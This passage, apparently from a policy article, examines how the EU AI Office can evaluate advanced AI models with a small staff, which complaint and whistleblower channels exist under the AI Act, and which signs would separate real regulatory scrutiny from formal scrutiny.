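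If checking one model properly took six people 20 business days, the time the code suggests for most evaluations, the 38 people on the safety team could check six models at once. That would leave only two people to read incident reports, risk reports and the answers to the Commission's requests. Hiring outside experts would help, though Christoph warns that few people are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models. The Office has at least appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, whose work includes model testing.

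Touzet's answer to the shortage was to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That makes sense for cyberattacks and loss of control. It would do less for job applicants, because an older, cheaper model may well be scoring their CVs. Discrimination was not among the topics Virkkunen named in August.

### Who can report a problem

A small office can learn a lot from people who already know where to look. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three new channels, all confidential:

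- People and companies can use a complaint tool to report providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises.
- People who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose AI models can use a whistleblower tool.
- Downstream providers have a channel of their own for reporting the companies whose models they build on.

The small firm with the CV-screening software can file a formal complaint if the large company will not explain the model's limitations. If the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the firm before closing the case. The firm may still hesitate to report the company its product depends on.

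The applicant the software ranked last has fewer options. The complaint tool covers systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. The CV-screening product is neither, so a complaint about it goes to a national authority. There is no equivalent tool for complaining about the large company's model.

The whistleblower tool may be the most valuable of the three for evaluation, because employees can know things that may be missing from the documents a company sends to officials. For example, an employee can know that the company ran a test five times and reported the best result, or that a manager cancelled a test that was going badly.

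### Signs to look for

Much of this work is confidential, and the implementing regulation does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation. Officials may be doing more than the public can see. Some signs would still separate real scrutiny from formal scrutiny:

| Where to look | Formal scrutiny | Real scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to providers | Does a policy or report exist? | What went wrong in your tests, and can we see the transcripts? |
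| Declared figures | Officials file them | Officials compare them with contracts, logs or other companies' figures |
| Testing | The provider repeats its own tests | Independent experts run tests that the provider has not seen |
| Commitments | General promises | Specific changes with a deadline and somebody to check them |
| Effect on the provider | A longer report | A changed test, a new safeguard or a delayed release |
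| End of a case | The Commission closes it without explanation | The Commission publishes what it checked and why it was satisfied |

The second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic meets part of the first test, because officials asked about specific incidents and what the companies had changed. It is not publicly known whether officials checked the answers.

Formal proceedings in December or January would show that the Commission was willing to act, but not that it had tested anything, because it can bring a case entirely on documents. It can also evaluate a model without opening a case. A fine would not necessarily show testing either. A fine for answering late would protect the Commission's power to ask questions, but nobody would learn more about the model.

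The Commission could make its work easier to judge without revealing trade secrets. Each year it could publish how many models it tested, how many claims by providers it checked against other evidence, and how many of those claims were wrong.
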